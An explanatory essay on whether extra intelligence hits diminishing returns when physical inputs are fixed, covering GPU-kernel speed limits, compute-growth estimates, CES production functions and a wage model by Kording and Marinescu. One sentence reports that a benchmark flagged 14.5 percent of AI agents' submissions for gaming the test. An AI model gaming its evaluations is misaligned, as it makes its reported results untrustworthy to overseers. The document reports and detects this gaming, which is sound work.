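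Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, the Nvidia benchmark that the Amazon team used, calculate that limit from the chip's specifications:

minimum time = the larger of (arithmetic needed ÷ peak arithmetic speed) and (data moved ÷ memory bandwidth)

In one example, the program has to move about 126 megabytes, which takes 0.016 milliseconds at 8 terabytes a second. The arithmetic takes 0.06 milliseconds, so no program can finish in less time than that.

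The agents' programs ran 4.4 times as fast on average as Nvidia's baseline, which AI agents had already optimized. The benchmark's limits show roughly how much headroom remained:

| Type of problem | Number | Speedup achieved | Speedup at the limit | Headroom left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single operations | 94 | 4.0 | about 10 | about 2.5 |
| Several operations combined | 82 | 3.6 | about 10 | about 2.8 |
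| Low-precision arithmetic | 33 | 9.2 | about 38 | about 4 |

How close the agents' programs seem to the limit depends on the measure. In the low-precision group, the agents removed about nine-tenths of the avoidable running time, yet a perfect program would still do four times as much work on the same chip. Lin and colleagues found almost no correlation (r = 0.10) between a program's speedup and its remaining distance from the limit. A program that is ten times faster than the old one can still be more than ten times slower than the limit.

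The gains diminished over the run. The first 15 percent of the run produced 73 to 85 percent of the improvement in the benchmark's score, which ranges from 0 to 1, with 1 at the limit. The score exaggerates how much the speed gains slowed, because it flattens as a program nears the limit. One low-precision program went from 6 to 27 times the baseline speed over 270 steps.

Like the first LEDs, some of the better designs performed worse at first. When that program was running at 9.7 times the baseline speed, an agent replaced a central part of it with a new design, and the speed fell to 1.5 times the baseline. Two steps later, after another agent had moved the new part into the best program so far, the speed was 14 times the baseline. A search that kept only improvements would have discarded the new design.

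The agents also ran short of a physical input, chip time for testing their work. Early on, they queued for chips that were only about 13 percent busy, because each agent reserved a chip while still preparing its program. A set of fixes multiplied the number of programs tested per hour by 3.6 with the same number of chips and agents. Qu and colleagues conclude that reliable measurements, not the number of agents, limited the search, though they have not tested this by varying the number of agents.

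The limit changes with the task. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) used two limits for the same problems, because a program that rounds its numbers more coarsely can finish sooner than the limit for precise arithmetic. Such a program is better only if the user does not need the extra precision. A reliable limit can also expose cheating. When a program runs faster than the limit, Lin and colleagues check both the calculated limit and the program. They flagged 14.5 percent of their own agents' submissions for gaming the test.

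### How far computing could go

The Amazon agents had to carry out a prescribed calculation. Computing has much more room for improvement, because engineers can also change the calculation and the chip. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates how much each kind of change could add to effective computing power, which counts better software as though it were more hardware.

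| Source of improvement | Estimated room for growth |
|---|---|
| Better software on the same chips | about a trillion times |
| Better chips of the present kind | about 200 times |
| Better chips of any conventional kind | about 3 million times |
| More chips, using solar energy that reaches Earth | about 300,000 times |

The software figure is an operating limit, since it holds the chips fixed. Forethought started from an estimate that a person's lifetime of learning takes 10²⁴ calculations, and assumed that training GPT-6, which OpenAI had not yet released, would take 10²⁹. If each calculation were equally useful, a machine that learned as efficiently as a person would need 100,000 times fewer. Forethought then multiplied this improvement by between 10,000 and 10 billion, arguing that neither human brains nor human schooling are the best possible. The resulting gain in efficiency ranges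 from a billionfold to a quadrillionfold, with a trillionfold in the middle, so the estimate is little more than a reasoned guess. Forethought calls the note rough.

The chip figures have a firmer basis. The 200-fold gain is a design limit for chips of the present kind. The larger figure is based on Landauer's principle, under which erasing a bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat. At room temperature, one joule is enough for at most about 3 × 10²⁰ erasures. At roughly ten erasures per calculation, that allows 3 × 10¹⁹ calculations per joule, compared with about 10¹³ today. Even this may be only a design limit, because a computer that never erased anything could in principle do more calculations per joule.

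Adding chips would increase the physical input without making the machine better. Forethought estimates that AI's share of the world's electricity could rise 100-fold, and that solar power on Earth could raise the total supply 3,000-fold. Collecting all the sun's output in space would multiply the supply by another billion.

Forethought sets aside diminishing returns, regulation and other human constraints, any of which could stop progress long before it reaches these limits. A trillionfold increase in effective computing power would not improve everything else by the same factor. Applying all of it to the aerodynamics of a good wind turbine could raise the turbine's output by a fifth or perhaps a third. That estimate covers only improvements to the turbine, and leaves open whether so much computing power would instead find something better than a wind turbine.

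### Applying the test

How much more intelligence could add depends on how far present performance is from the relevant limit, and on whether the design can change in the time that matters. If the design is fixed, saturation is close when that gap is small, but more intelligence may still improve performance when it is large. If the design can change, the gap has to be recalculated using the new design's limit.

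If a wind farm's turbines have fifteen years of use left, their blades and towers are fixed for that time. Even perfect aerodynamics would therefore add at most about a third to their peak efficiency, and AI may be more useful for predicting breakdowns. When the turbines wear out, the owner can replace them with a different design. Blades 50% longer would sweep 2.25 times the area, if the site has room and local planners agree.

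## The mathematics of one fixed input

An engineer can calculate the physical limit of a turbine, but nobody can do the same for a hospital or a national economy. Economists use a production function instead, and infer the headroom from what people now pay for each input. Kording and Marinescu chose a standard one, the CES function:

Y = [τP^ρ + (1 − τ)I^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is output, P is the physical input and I is intelligence. The weight τ (tau), between 0 and 1, reflects the importance of the physical input. The exponent ρ (rho) determines the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), which measures how easily one input replaces the other. CES stands for "constant elasticity of substitution", because σ is the same at every mix of P and I. Doubling both inputs doubles output.

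Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, define σ by how buyers respond to price changes. If intelligence becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to the physical input, a buyer who wants the most output for the money raises the ratio of intelligence to physical input by σ percent. If σ is 0.6, the ratio rises by only 0.6 percent, so the buyer spends a smaller share of the budget on intelligence. If σ is zero, the ratio never changes, as with left and right shoes.

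The pile of books from the first section is a special case. With σ at 0.5 (so ρ is −1) and equal weights, the function becomes:

1/Y = ½ × 1/P + ½ × 1/I

Since Y is tasks per hour, 1/Y is the time each task takes. The first term is the physical minimum time, and the second is the wasted time, which halves whenever intelligence doubles. The function therefore reproduces the table for the books. Amdahl's law has the same form.

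### The gain from one more unit

The marginal product of intelligence is the derivative of Y with respect to I, with P constant. The expression in square brackets equals Y^ρ, so the chain rule gives:

marginal product of I = (1 − τ) × I^(ρ−1) × Y^(1−ρ) = (1 − τ) × (Y/I)^(1/σ)

The result depends on what happens to Y/I, the output per unit of intelligence, as intelligence grows.

When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so I^ρ shrinks towards zero as I grows. Only the physical term remains in the brackets, and output approaches the finite limit τ^(1/ρ) × P. Output per unit of intelligence and the marginal product of intelligence therefore both fall towards zero.

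When σ is 1, the CES function becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, Y = P^τ × I^(1−τ). The marginal product of I is (1 − τ) × (P/I)^τ. It also falls toward zero as I increases, but so slowly that output grows without limit.

When σ is above 1, the intelligence term dominates as intelligence grows. Output per unit of intelligence and the marginal product of intelligence both fall toward the same positive limit, (1 − τ)^(1/ρ). Each added unit yields less than the one before, but never less than that limit.

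The table shows all three cases for equal weights and a physical input of 1.

| Intelligence | Output, σ = 0.5 | Marginal product | Output, σ = 1 | Marginal product | Output, σ = 2 | Marginal product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 0.017 | 3.16 | 0.16 | 4.33 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 0.0002 | 10.0 | 0.05 | 30.3 | 0.28 |
| No limit | 2 | 0 | no limit | 0 | no limit | 0.25 |

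Intelligence in this formula is not the same thing as computing power. Kording and Marinescu allow for a second kind of diminishing return, in which doubling AI capital less than doubles intelligence. The marginal product of AI capital is then:

marginal product of AI capital = marginal product of I × extra intelligence per unit of AI capital

If the second factor falls to zero, so does the return to AI capital, even when σ is above 1 and output has no ceiling. Falling returns to computing power therefore do not by themselves show saturation. When output does have a ceiling, this second effect slows the approach to it but does not change its height.

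### Why abundant intelligence earns a shrinking share

In a competitive market, each unit of an input earns its marginal product. The income share of intelligence is therefore its quantity times its marginal product, divided by output:

income share of I = (1 − τ) × (I/Y)^ρ

When the two inputs are complements (σ below 1), ρ is negative and I/Y grows without limit as intelligence increases, so intelligence's share of income falls towards zero and nearly all income goes to the physical input. If σ is 1, intelligence's share stays at 1 − τ, and if σ is above 1, it rises towards 100 percent.

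This share, written as a decimal, is also the percentage by which output rises when intelligence rises by 1 percent. Suppose intelligence now earns half of all income and σ is 0.6. Another 1 percent of intelligence then adds 0.5 percent to output. After a tenfold increase in intelligence, its share is 18 percent, and another 1 percent adds 0.18 percent. After a thousandfold increase, its share is about 1 percent, and another 1 percent adds about 0.01 percent.

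The owners of intelligence can earn less in absolute terms. In the table's first case, a tenfold increase in intelligence raises output by 82 percent but cuts the price of intelligence to a thirtieth of what it was, so the total paid for it falls from 0.50 to 0.17.

Trammell and Korinek use food as an example. When food was much scarcer, people spent a larger share of their incomes on it, because other goods were poor substitutes. By contrast, factory goods were good substitutes for handmade ones, so people spent a larger share of their incomes on factory goods as they became plentiful. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, apply the same reasoning to whole sectors. Agriculture improved quickly and its share of the economy fell, and they suggest that whatever is "essential and yet hard to improve" may limit growth.

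### The height of the ceiling

The ceiling, τ^(1/ρ) × P, is hard to use directly because the value of τ depends on the units chosen for P and I. Kording and Marinescu set τ at 0.2 for illustration, which does not mean that the physical input earns 20 percent of income. Its present income share, s, is a better starting point because it has no units:

s = τ × (P/Y)^ρ

Dividing the ceiling by present output gives:

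ceiling ÷ present output = [τ × (P/Y)^ρ]^(1/ρ) = s^(1/ρ) = s^(−σ/(1−σ))

This is the headroom ratio of the previous section, worked out from incomes instead of physics. It needs only two numbers.

| Physical input's income share today | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.6 | σ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 1.4 | 7.5 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.8 | 512 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 11.2 | about 1.95 million |

A high income share for the physical input means that it is already the scarce one, so extra intelligence has little left to add.

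National accounts divide income between capital and labor, not between physical inputs and intelligence, so s has to be estimated. According to Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, labor has earned about 65 percent of income in American private business since 1950 and capital 35 percent. Computers now earn about 3 percent. Kording and Marinescu put manual occupations at 30 percent of American earnings. Counting manual pay and all capital except computers as physical gives:

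s ≈ 0.65 × 0.30 + 0.35 − 0.03 ≈ 0.52

This estimate is crude, since excluding software from that capital would lower the figure and counting the in-person work of surgeons and teachers would raise it. But it suggests the middle row of the table is the most relevant for the economy as a whole.

Choosing the column is much harder. Kording and Marinescu use a σ of 0.6 as their baseline and try values from 0.5 to 0.9. With s at one half, the ceiling rises from 2 to 512 times present output over that range. Near the top, even rounding matters. A σ of 0.9 corresponds to a ρ of −0.111, which they round to −0.1, and this doubles the ceiling to 1,024.

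So "bounded" can describe an economy that never triples, or one that could grow so much that the bound would have no practical importance. Any constant σ below 1 is enough for intelligence to saturate, but concluding that AI will therefore have modest effects requires a σ well below 1, which is much harder to establish. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes the research group Epoch AI on the same difficulty in AI research. Epoch wrote that the strength of the complementarity was crucial to how far software could accelerate before a shortage of computing power stopped it, and that it knew of no good estimate of that strength.

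### The speed of the approach

A finite increase in intelligence gets only part of the way to the ceiling. If intelligence grows by a factor λ (lambda) while the physical input stays fixed, then:

new output ÷ present output = [s + (1 − s) × λ^ρ]^(1/ρ)

With s at one half, this gives:

| Intelligence multiplied by | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.6 | σ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.36 | 1.40 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 2.11 | 2.94 |
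| 100 | 1.98 | 2.64 | 7.5 |
| 1,000 | 2.00 | 2.79 | 16.6 |
| 1 million | 2.00 | 2.83 | 88 |
| No limit | 2 | 2.83 | 512 |

When σ is 0.6, a tenfold increase in intelligence produces about 60 percent of the possible gain in output, and a thousandfold increase produces nearly all of it. When σ is 0.9, a millionfold increase brings output to about a sixth of its ceiling, and reaching half the ceiling would take about a 7-billion-fold increase.

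In their fastest scenario, Kording and Marinescu assume that AI capital doubles every six months. If intelligence itself grew that fast, it would rise a thousandfold in five years and a millionfold in ten. At a σ of 0.6, output would be close to its ceiling within five years, and further progress in AI would add almost nothing until the physical input grew. Output would also have a ceiling at a σ of 0.9, but the ceiling would not be noticeable even after ten years, when each doubling of intelligence would still raise output by about 13 percent.

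### A fixed budget instead of a fixed quantity

So far the physical input has been a fixed quantity, such as one pair of hands or one drone. Many organizations have a fixed budget instead. When intelligence becomes cheap, they can spend the savings on whatever now limits their output.

Benjamin Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025) models a laboratory that divides a fixed budget between tasks done by machines and tasks done by people. Only the machines improve, so human work is the bottleneck and takes the place of P. Here s is the share of the budget spent on human work.

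His ceiling follows from the earlier one in two steps. As machine work becomes almost free, the laboratory can spend its whole budget on the bottleneck, which buys 1/s times as much of it as before. The ceiling is proportional to the quantity of the bottleneck input, so it rises by the same factor:

s^(−σ/(1−σ)) × 1/s = s^(−1/(1−σ))

Labor accounts for about two-thirds of research spending in the United States and other rich countries. With s at 2/3 and σ at 0.5, a laboratory with a fixed staff could reach at most 1.5 times its present speed, while one that can move money from machines to people could reach at most 2.25 times. With s at 1/2 and σ at 0.6, the same flexibility raises the ceiling from 2.8 to 5.7 times the present speed.

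Output also approaches the higher ceiling more slowly as machines improve. In the laboratory example, machines that are ten times as productive raise output to 1.43 of a possible 1.5 when staff numbers are fixed, but to only 1.68 of a possible 2.25 when the budget is fixed. Very small improvements have nearly the same effect in both cases, because the laboratory had already balanced its spending and gains almost nothing by moving a little of it. If machines become 1 percent more productive, output rises by about a third of a percent either way.

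The ceiling depends on whether organizations can buy more of the bottleneck input. A single laboratory can usually hire more people or buy another microscope without affecting prices. Jones takes prices as given, partly because research is only about 3 percent of the economy. But if every organization tried at once to buy more of an input whose supply could not grow, they would mostly bid up its price. In the extreme case, the larger budget would buy the same quantity as before, and the ceiling would fall from 2.25 back to 1.5.

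A trial in one company can therefore show a bigger gain than the whole economy could achieve over the same period. Kording and Marinescu hold the economy's physical capital and labor fixed in their simulations of AI growth, so the lower ceiling applies to their argument, but it understates what a single firm deciding whether to buy AI could gain.

### Extrapolating from today's mix

Both formulas assume that σ stays the same however abundant intelligence becomes, but economists can estimate it only from mixes of inputs that people have already used. And the 0.6 that Kording and Marinescu borrowed from manufacturing does not measure how easily intelligence replaces physical inputs. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines how easily researchers' thinking can replace computing power in AI development.

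The first row of the speed table shows that doubling intelligence raises output by 33 percent if σ is 0.5 and by 40 percent if it is 0.9. Even an experimenter who doubled the intelligence in a business would have to measure its output to within a couple of percent to distinguish a ceiling of 2 (σ = 0.5) from a ceiling of 512 (σ = 0.9).

σ also need not be constant. Trammell and Korinek point out that the σ between capital and labor may depend on which is more abundant, and may drift over time for other reasons. They still consider a constant σ a helpful starting point for exploring ideas about growth, which is a more modest use than predicting a ceiling.

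To see how much this matters, suppose that s is one half and that σ is exactly 0.6 until intelligence has grown tenfold. Output is then 2.11 times its present level, and the physical input's income share has risen to 0.82. If σ changes at that point, the ceiling formula can start again from the new share:

| σ after the tenfold increase | Ceiling relative to present output |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.3 |
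| 0.6 | 2.8 |
| 0.9 | about 12 |
| 1 or more | none |

All four economies would look identical up to the tenfold increase, so no one could tell them apart even with perfect data from that period. A σ that always stayed below 1 would not guarantee a ceiling either. If it approached 1 quickly enough as intelligence grew, output could still rise without limit, though very slowly.

It is unclear whether σ would rise or fall. It might fall, because people make the easy substitutions first. A delivery company with a better route planner can save a lot of driving, but once every van takes the best route, no further planning can replace a van. It might also rise, because abundant intelligence could find replacements that nobody has thought of. Kording and Marinescu write that technology could turn physical tasks into virtual ones, which would in effect raise σ.

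The shape of the function is also an assumption. *Modeling a constant compute automated AI R&D process* compares the CES function with a different kind of model for AI research. It argues that returns might stay high for a while if present systems are far below the maximum intelligence that a given amount of computing power could support. That gap depends on technology, and an income share today may not reveal it.

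Computers provide a partial test because they have already become thousands of times cheaper. Jones and Tonetti found that computers' share of income in American private business has fallen from about 4.3 percent to 3.0 percent since 2000, even though the amount of computing has grown enormously. They interpret this as what we would expect if σ is below 1.

The fall in computers' share of income is in the right direction but much too small for a σ of 0.6 with unchanged uses for computers. Kording and Marinescu report that the price of computing halves about every two years, which makes it nearly 6,000 times cheaper over 25 years. In a CES function, spending on computers relative to everything else changes in proportion to their relative price raised to the power 1 − σ. At a σ of 0.6, that ratio would have fallen to about a thirtieth of its starting value, leaving computers with 0.14 percent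 of income instead of 3 percent. A constant σ of about 0.96 would fit the observed fall better. In the late 1990s the share rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent, although computers were getting cheaper then too.

Jones and Tonetti's own model suggests why. Their σ, which they set at 0.3, measures how easily one task can substitute for another while the division of work between people and machines stays fixed. When machines become cheap enough to take over more tasks, capital replaces labor more easily than σ alone would imply. On that reading, computers kept much of their income because people kept finding new work for them. If the same happens with AI, a ceiling calculated from its present uses will be too low.

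## A model of output and wages when only AI grows

A ceiling on output does not determine how much of the income goes to workers. To study wages, Kording and Marinescu split the economy into a physical sector and an intelligence sector. Both use labor, but the physical sector combines it with capital such as buildings and machines, while the intelligence sector combines it with AI capital. In the model, workers are identical and move freely between the sectors until both pay the same wage.

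Surgery and classroom teaching count as physical, since somebody has to be there, while writing software or drafting a contract counts as intelligence. The two outputs are:

P = [α × K_P^ρ + (1 − α) × L_P^ρ]^(1/ρ)

I = [a^(1−r) × K_I^r + (1 − a)^(1−r) × L_I^r]^(θ/r)

K_P and L_P are the capital and labor in physical work, K_I is AI capital, and L_I is the labor in intelligence work. The weight α reflects the importance of capital in physical work, and *a* is the share of intelligence tasks that AI does. The CES function from the previous section combines P and I into total output.

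The intelligence formula comes from Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), which applies it to the whole economy. AI capital is spread evenly over the automated tasks and workers are spread over the rest, which gives the exponents *a* and 1 − *a*. Raising *a* affects wages differently from raising K_I, because raising *a* automates more tasks, taking them away from people, while raising K_I gives machines more computing power for the tasks they already do.

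The exponent θ (theta) sets the strength of the second kind of diminishing return from the previous section, which slows the approach to the ceiling without lowering it. When θ is 1, doubling both AI capital and labor doubles the intelligence sector's output. Kording and Marinescu set θ at 0.94, so doubling both raises output by 92 percent. At 0.6, the lowest value they try, doubling both raises output by 52 percent.

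### Where the numbers come from

| Quantity | Baseline | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| σ between physical and intelligence output | 0.6 | capital and labor in U.S. manufacturing |
| σ between capital and labor in physical work | 0.6 | the same estimate |
| σ between intelligence tasks | 2.2 | estimates for similar physical goods |
| Returns to scale in intelligence, θ | 0.94 | professional services firms |
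| Weight on physical output, τ | 0.20 | chosen to illustrate a hump in wages |
| Weight on capital in physical work, α | 0.70 | chosen to illustrate a hump in wages |
| Physical capital | 1.38 | 4.6 per worker, for 30 percent of workers |
| AI capital | 9 | large enough to make automation worthwhile |

Total labor is 1. The 30 percent figure is the share of American workers whose jobs require using their feet or legs. This is a poor match for the definition of physical work because it would leave out many teachers. Kording and Marinescu also report that manual occupations account for 44 percent of employment and 30 percent of earnings. Those figures exclude teachers and health-care practitioners, and adding them would raise the shares to about 56 and 46 percent.

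The most important number is the σ of 0.6 between the sectors. Oberfield and Raval (2021), in *Micro Data and Macro Technology*, built it up from data on individual factories. By comparing plants in places with different wages, they estimated a σ between capital and labor of 0.3 to 0.5 within a plant. The figure for a whole industry is higher, because when wages rise, plants that use more machinery can undercut the others and take some of their customers. In the simplest version of their model:

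σ of the industry = (1 − χ) × σ within plants + χ × elasticity of demand

Here χ (chi) runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much plants differ in their use of capital. If σ within plants is 0.4, the elasticity of demand is 4, and χ is 0.05, then the industry's σ is 0.58. Their full calculation gives an industry σ of 0.5 to 0.7 for American manufacturing.

Oberfield and Raval's estimate is careful, but it measures substitution between capital and labor rather than between physical inputs and intelligence. Kording and Marinescu reason that capital resembles a physical input and labor resembles intelligence, but much factory labor is lifting and carrying, and much factory capital is computers. Oberfield and Raval also list other researchers' estimates, which range from 0.5 to 1.6, and they treat their own as a local measure of how the mix of inputs responds to a small change in prices. When they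 also allow the available technology to change, they find that σ lies between their estimate and 1. So even if the analogy were perfect, σ over decades could be high enough to put the ceiling far above current output.

Epoch AI made a more direct comparison, between remote and in-person work. It classified 34 percent of American job tasks as remote and considered values of σ from 0.5 to 10. Under these assumptions, multiplying remote labor by 100 to 1,000 would double U.S. output at the low end and raise it more than tenfold at the high end. Epoch's analyst thought the high end more likely.

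The case for a high σ rests mainly on the pandemic. Roughly a third of American workers switched to remote work, yet output fell by only 9.2 percent between the end of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020, and much of that fall may have come from people leaving work altogether. But the tasks that moved online were presumably the easiest to move, so their success is weak evidence about jobs like nursing or roofing. Epoch AI acknowledges that output statistics may also have missed a fall in quality, for example when doctors saw patients by video. The pandemic is therefore stronger evidence that many office jobs can be done remotely than that σ is 10.

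### Two effects on wages

Automation pushes wages up by raising output, because cheap and plentiful AI takes over tasks that scarce workers were doing and gives the physical sector better designs, schedules and advice. Kording and Marinescu call this the scale effect. Automation also pushes wages down through the reallocation effect, as people who lose intelligence jobs crowd into physical ones. Marinescu compared this, in Penn Today, to having more and more drivers for the same number of cars.

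With the same σ between the sectors as between capital and labor in physical work, the two effects combine in a short formula:

percentage change in wage ≈ (percentage change in output − percentage change in physical employment share) ÷ σ

If automation raises output by 3 percent and the share of workers in physical jobs rises from 50 to 51 percent, a 2 percent increase, wages rise by about 1.7 percent. If the share rises to 52 percent instead, wages fall by the same amount. Dividing by σ magnifies the wage change in either direction, although σ also affects how much output and employment change.

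When the two values of σ differ, Kording and Marinescu add a third term:

(1/σ_P − 1/σ) × percentage change in physical output

Here σ_P is the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor in physical work. Physical output grows as workers move into that work, so this term pushes wages up if σ is greater than σ_P and down if σ is less than σ_P.

Automation can therefore lower wages only if the share of workers in intelligence jobs shrinks. Even then, wages may not fall, because output may grow enough to make up for the crowding. In their op-ed, Körding and Marinescu mistakenly give a rise in this share as the warning sign, but Körding's own post correctly gives a fall.

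They also derive a stricter test. Suppose 60 percent of workers have physical jobs, and automation moves another 1 percent of the workforce into them, which raises the number of physical workers by 1.67 percent. Wages will fall if the intelligence sector's output grows by less than 1.67 percent. If that sector earns half of all income, wages will rise when its output grows by more than 3.3 percent. Between those two growth rates, the test is inconclusive. A statistical agency could in principle collect all these figures, but it would have to separate the effects of automation from, say, an aging population's demand for care workers.

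The wage in the model is a quantity of goods, so when it falls, workers can buy less. This answers one reader of Kording's post, who objected that AI will make things cheaper, so purchasing power matters more than wages.

### When AI capital is fixed

Kording and Marinescu first hold both kinds of capital constant while the automated share of tasks rises from zero to one. "AI is not growing, but we have a ton of it," as Marinescu told Penn Today. In their baseline, wages rise and then fall. Solving their equations with the baseline values gives the following path, with output and wages set at 100 before any automation:

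| Intelligence tasks automated | Workers in physical jobs | Output | Wage | Labor's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18% | 100 | 100 | 86% |
| 10% | 44% | 281 | 129 | 40% |
| 30% | 60% | 394 | 133 | 29% |
| 50% | 72% | 464 | 131 | 24% |
| 70% | 82% | 517 | 125 | 21% |
| 90% | 93% | 559 | 116 | 18% |
| 100% | 100% | 577 | 108 | 16% |

Wages peak when AI does about 30 percent of intelligence tasks. Marinescu told Business Insider about a third, according to Penn SP2's *The AI pay boost could peak sooner than you think, professor says*. Wages then fall by 19 percent between the peak and full automation, but end slightly higher than they began. Labor's share of income falls far more, because output grows nearly sixfold and most of the increase goes to the owners of AI and physical capital.

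Almost all of the wage gain comes from automating the first tenth of the tasks, largely because the simulation starts with a large stock of idle AI capital. Once the first tasks can be automated, the whole stock is used on them, and each gets more than a hundred times as much input as a task done by people. No real economy has automated in this way, so the steep early rise should not be read as a forecast.

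How much further wages can rise in the model depends on what share of intelligence tasks is already automated. Kording and Marinescu suggest that information technology had automated about 14 percent of these tasks by 2018, because routine jobs fell from 49 to 35 percent of all cognitive jobs. From that starting point, the baseline wage would rise less than 2 percent further, then fall 19 percent from its peak.

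But at that point the baseline also puts 48 percent of workers in physical jobs, compared with the 30 percent used to set the amount of physical capital. It gives labor 36 percent of income, while Jones and Tonetti put labor's share in American private business at about 65 percent. So the baseline does not describe the present economy, and the distance to its peak is not a reliable guide to how much longer wages will rise.

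Whether wages rise and then fall also depends on the two weights that Kording and Marinescu chose for illustration. They acknowledge this and test other values. If the weight on physical output is 0.35 instead of 0.20, wages rise throughout and end about 22 percent higher than they began. A higher weight on capital in physical work makes the later fall in wages larger, because extra workers then add less.

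A lower σ between intelligence tasks makes wages rise more steeply and then fall more steeply. When the remaining human tasks are hard to do without, people keep their jobs and bargaining position for longer, then lose both at the end. This σ has no effect on wages after full automation, when no human intelligence tasks remain. Kording and Marinescu suspect that it will fall as automation proceeds, since the last tasks left to people are likely to be those where they have the largest advantage.

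They also assume the path of automation instead of deriving it from firms' decisions. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) describes a feedback effect that this assumption leaves out. As displaced workers push wages down, replacing the next worker saves less money, so automation slows. That would soften the later fall in wages, although firms might still automate nearly everything if AI became cheap enough.

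### More buildings and machines

The amount of physical capital, the other quantity held fixed, strongly affects wages. When Kording and Marinescu repeat the simulation with twice as much capital, wages rise faster and reach a higher peak. Solving the equations again gives a peak 27 percent above the baseline peak, reached when nearly half of tasks are automated instead of about 30 percent. Wages still fall by about 14 percent afterward.

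The 14 percent starting point is a more useful baseline. Full automation would leave wages 18 percent below their level there if physical capital had not changed, and 11 percent above it if physical capital had doubled by then.

According to the official figures that Kording and Marinescu cite, American capital input has grown by about 3.4 percent a year since 1987. At that rate it doubles in 21 years, so the same automation might raise wages if it took two decades but lower them if it took five years.

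Investment would probably speed up as well. In the baseline, the return on an extra unit of physical capital nearly triples as automation rises from 14 percent to 100 percent, because more workers need places and equipment. Kording and Marinescu expect owners to respond by building more, so a fixed capital stock is a reasonable assumption for a few years at most.

### When AI capital grows

The hump comes from a simulation in which AI capital stays constant, which Kording and Marinescu do not expect to happen. In their second set of simulations, automation takes five years, and AI capital keeps doubling during and after that period.

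| AI capital doubles every | σ between sectors | Wages during automation | Wages afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.6 | rise quickly | level off |
| 24 months | 0.6 | rise more slowly | keep rising toward the same limit |
| 24 months | 1.33 | fall before automation is complete | grow without limit |

With σ at 0.6, the hump disappears even at the slower rate of growth. If AI capital started at 9 and doubled every six months, wages would reach about seven times their pre-automation level after five years, within 4 percent of their ceiling. If it doubled every 24 months, they would reach a little over three times their pre-automation level in the same period. So on the baseline values, wages would fall only if AI spread into new tasks much faster than the total supply of effective computing power grew.

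Even with physical capital unchanged, this "bounded" transformation would bring output close to six times its level at the 14 percent starting point. That ceiling is roughly twice the one the previous section calculated for a σ of 0.6, because physical inputs earn a smaller share of income here and displaced workers add to the physical input when they change jobs. If output grew sixfold in five years, growth would average more than 40 percent a year, well above the mild effect that Kording and Marinescu attribute to economists.

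*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* describes the same race between two rates. In the long run, wages in that model grow at a rate of:

(growth of capital − rate at which the tasks left to labor shrink) ÷ σ

If capital grows too slowly, wages decline until they collapse to the level set by the productivity of the machines.

*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) finds a similar split between complements and substitutes in a model where machines become more productive as they collect data. If tasks are complements, the gain from better machines and the loss from crowding eventually cancel, and wages stagnate. If tasks are close enough substitutes, automation stops before it reaches every task and wages keep growing. Wages therefore depend on σ in several different models, but this agreement is not evidence about σ's actual value.

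### Wages against output

The σ between the sectors affects wages and output differently, and its effect on wages reverses over time. The next table shows results after full automation, with AI capital held at 9 in the first two columns of figures and growing without limit in the last.

| σ between sectors | Output | Wage | Highest possible wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.8 | 0.81 | 2.2 |
| 0.6 | 4.4 | 0.70 | 4.8 |
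| 0.9 | 5.3 | 0.43 | about 4 million |
| 1.33 | 5.8 | 0.27 | no limit |

If people will accept online classes or video consultations instead of in-person ones, the economy gets more out of its AI. But displaced workers then crowd into a sector that customers can do without, which lowers their pay. Raising σ from 0.5 to 0.9 increases output by 39 percent and cuts the wage by almost half.

As AI capital grows, higher values of σ eventually give higher wages. With AI doubling every 24 months, wages at a σ of 1.33 would overtake the ceiling for a σ of 0.6 after about 13 years, which is a long time for someone who loses a job in the second year. The figure of 4 million is too high to be meaningful in practice.

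### Robots and the "human domain"

All these simulations assume that people keep the physical work that requires them. Kording and Marinescu justify this by the slow fall in robot prices, which a later section examines. A reader of Kording's post replied that a lack of intelligence may be the main thing holding robots back. If so, better AI would speed up robotics too, and displaced workers would have no other work to move into.

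Kording and Marinescu answer that the sectors can be relabeled without changing the equations. The "human domain" becomes whatever work people still do because machines would cost too much or the law forbids them, and the "machine domain" becomes everything else. They grant that wages would fall to zero if capital could replace all labor, but consider this unlikely.

The reply's algebra is correct, but the relabeled model supports a different claim. Its bottleneck has changed from manual labor, materials or waiting time to whatever tasks people have kept for themselves, which might include jury service and exclude bricklaying. The σ of 0.6 was already a loose fit for physical inputs and intelligence, and there is even less reason to expect it to hold between human and machine tasks. The machine domain would also contain robots and factories, which cannot double every six months as software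 might. If the human domain keeps shrinking, the limit it places on output may keep rising. The model still supports the general point that tasks nobody can automate may hold back the rest, which economists had made before anyone applied it to physical work.

### Policy

Kording and Marinescu propose slowing automation and investing in physical capital. Slowing automation reduces output, though by less if intelligence has nearly saturated, and it allows time to add the buildings and equipment that displaced workers will need. They suggest subsidizing investment in areas such as construction and hospitality, and Marinescu gave coffee shops and restaurants as examples in Penn Today. The calculations with doubled physical capital support the advice to invest, which would be fairly safe even if their σ is wrong, because more physical capital raises wages in their model at any σ below 1.

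*The AI Layoff Trap* gives another reason to slow automation. When a company replaces its staff, other companies lose some of their customers, but the company considers only its own savings. Companies therefore automate more than is best for them as a group, and falling wages correct only part of the excess.

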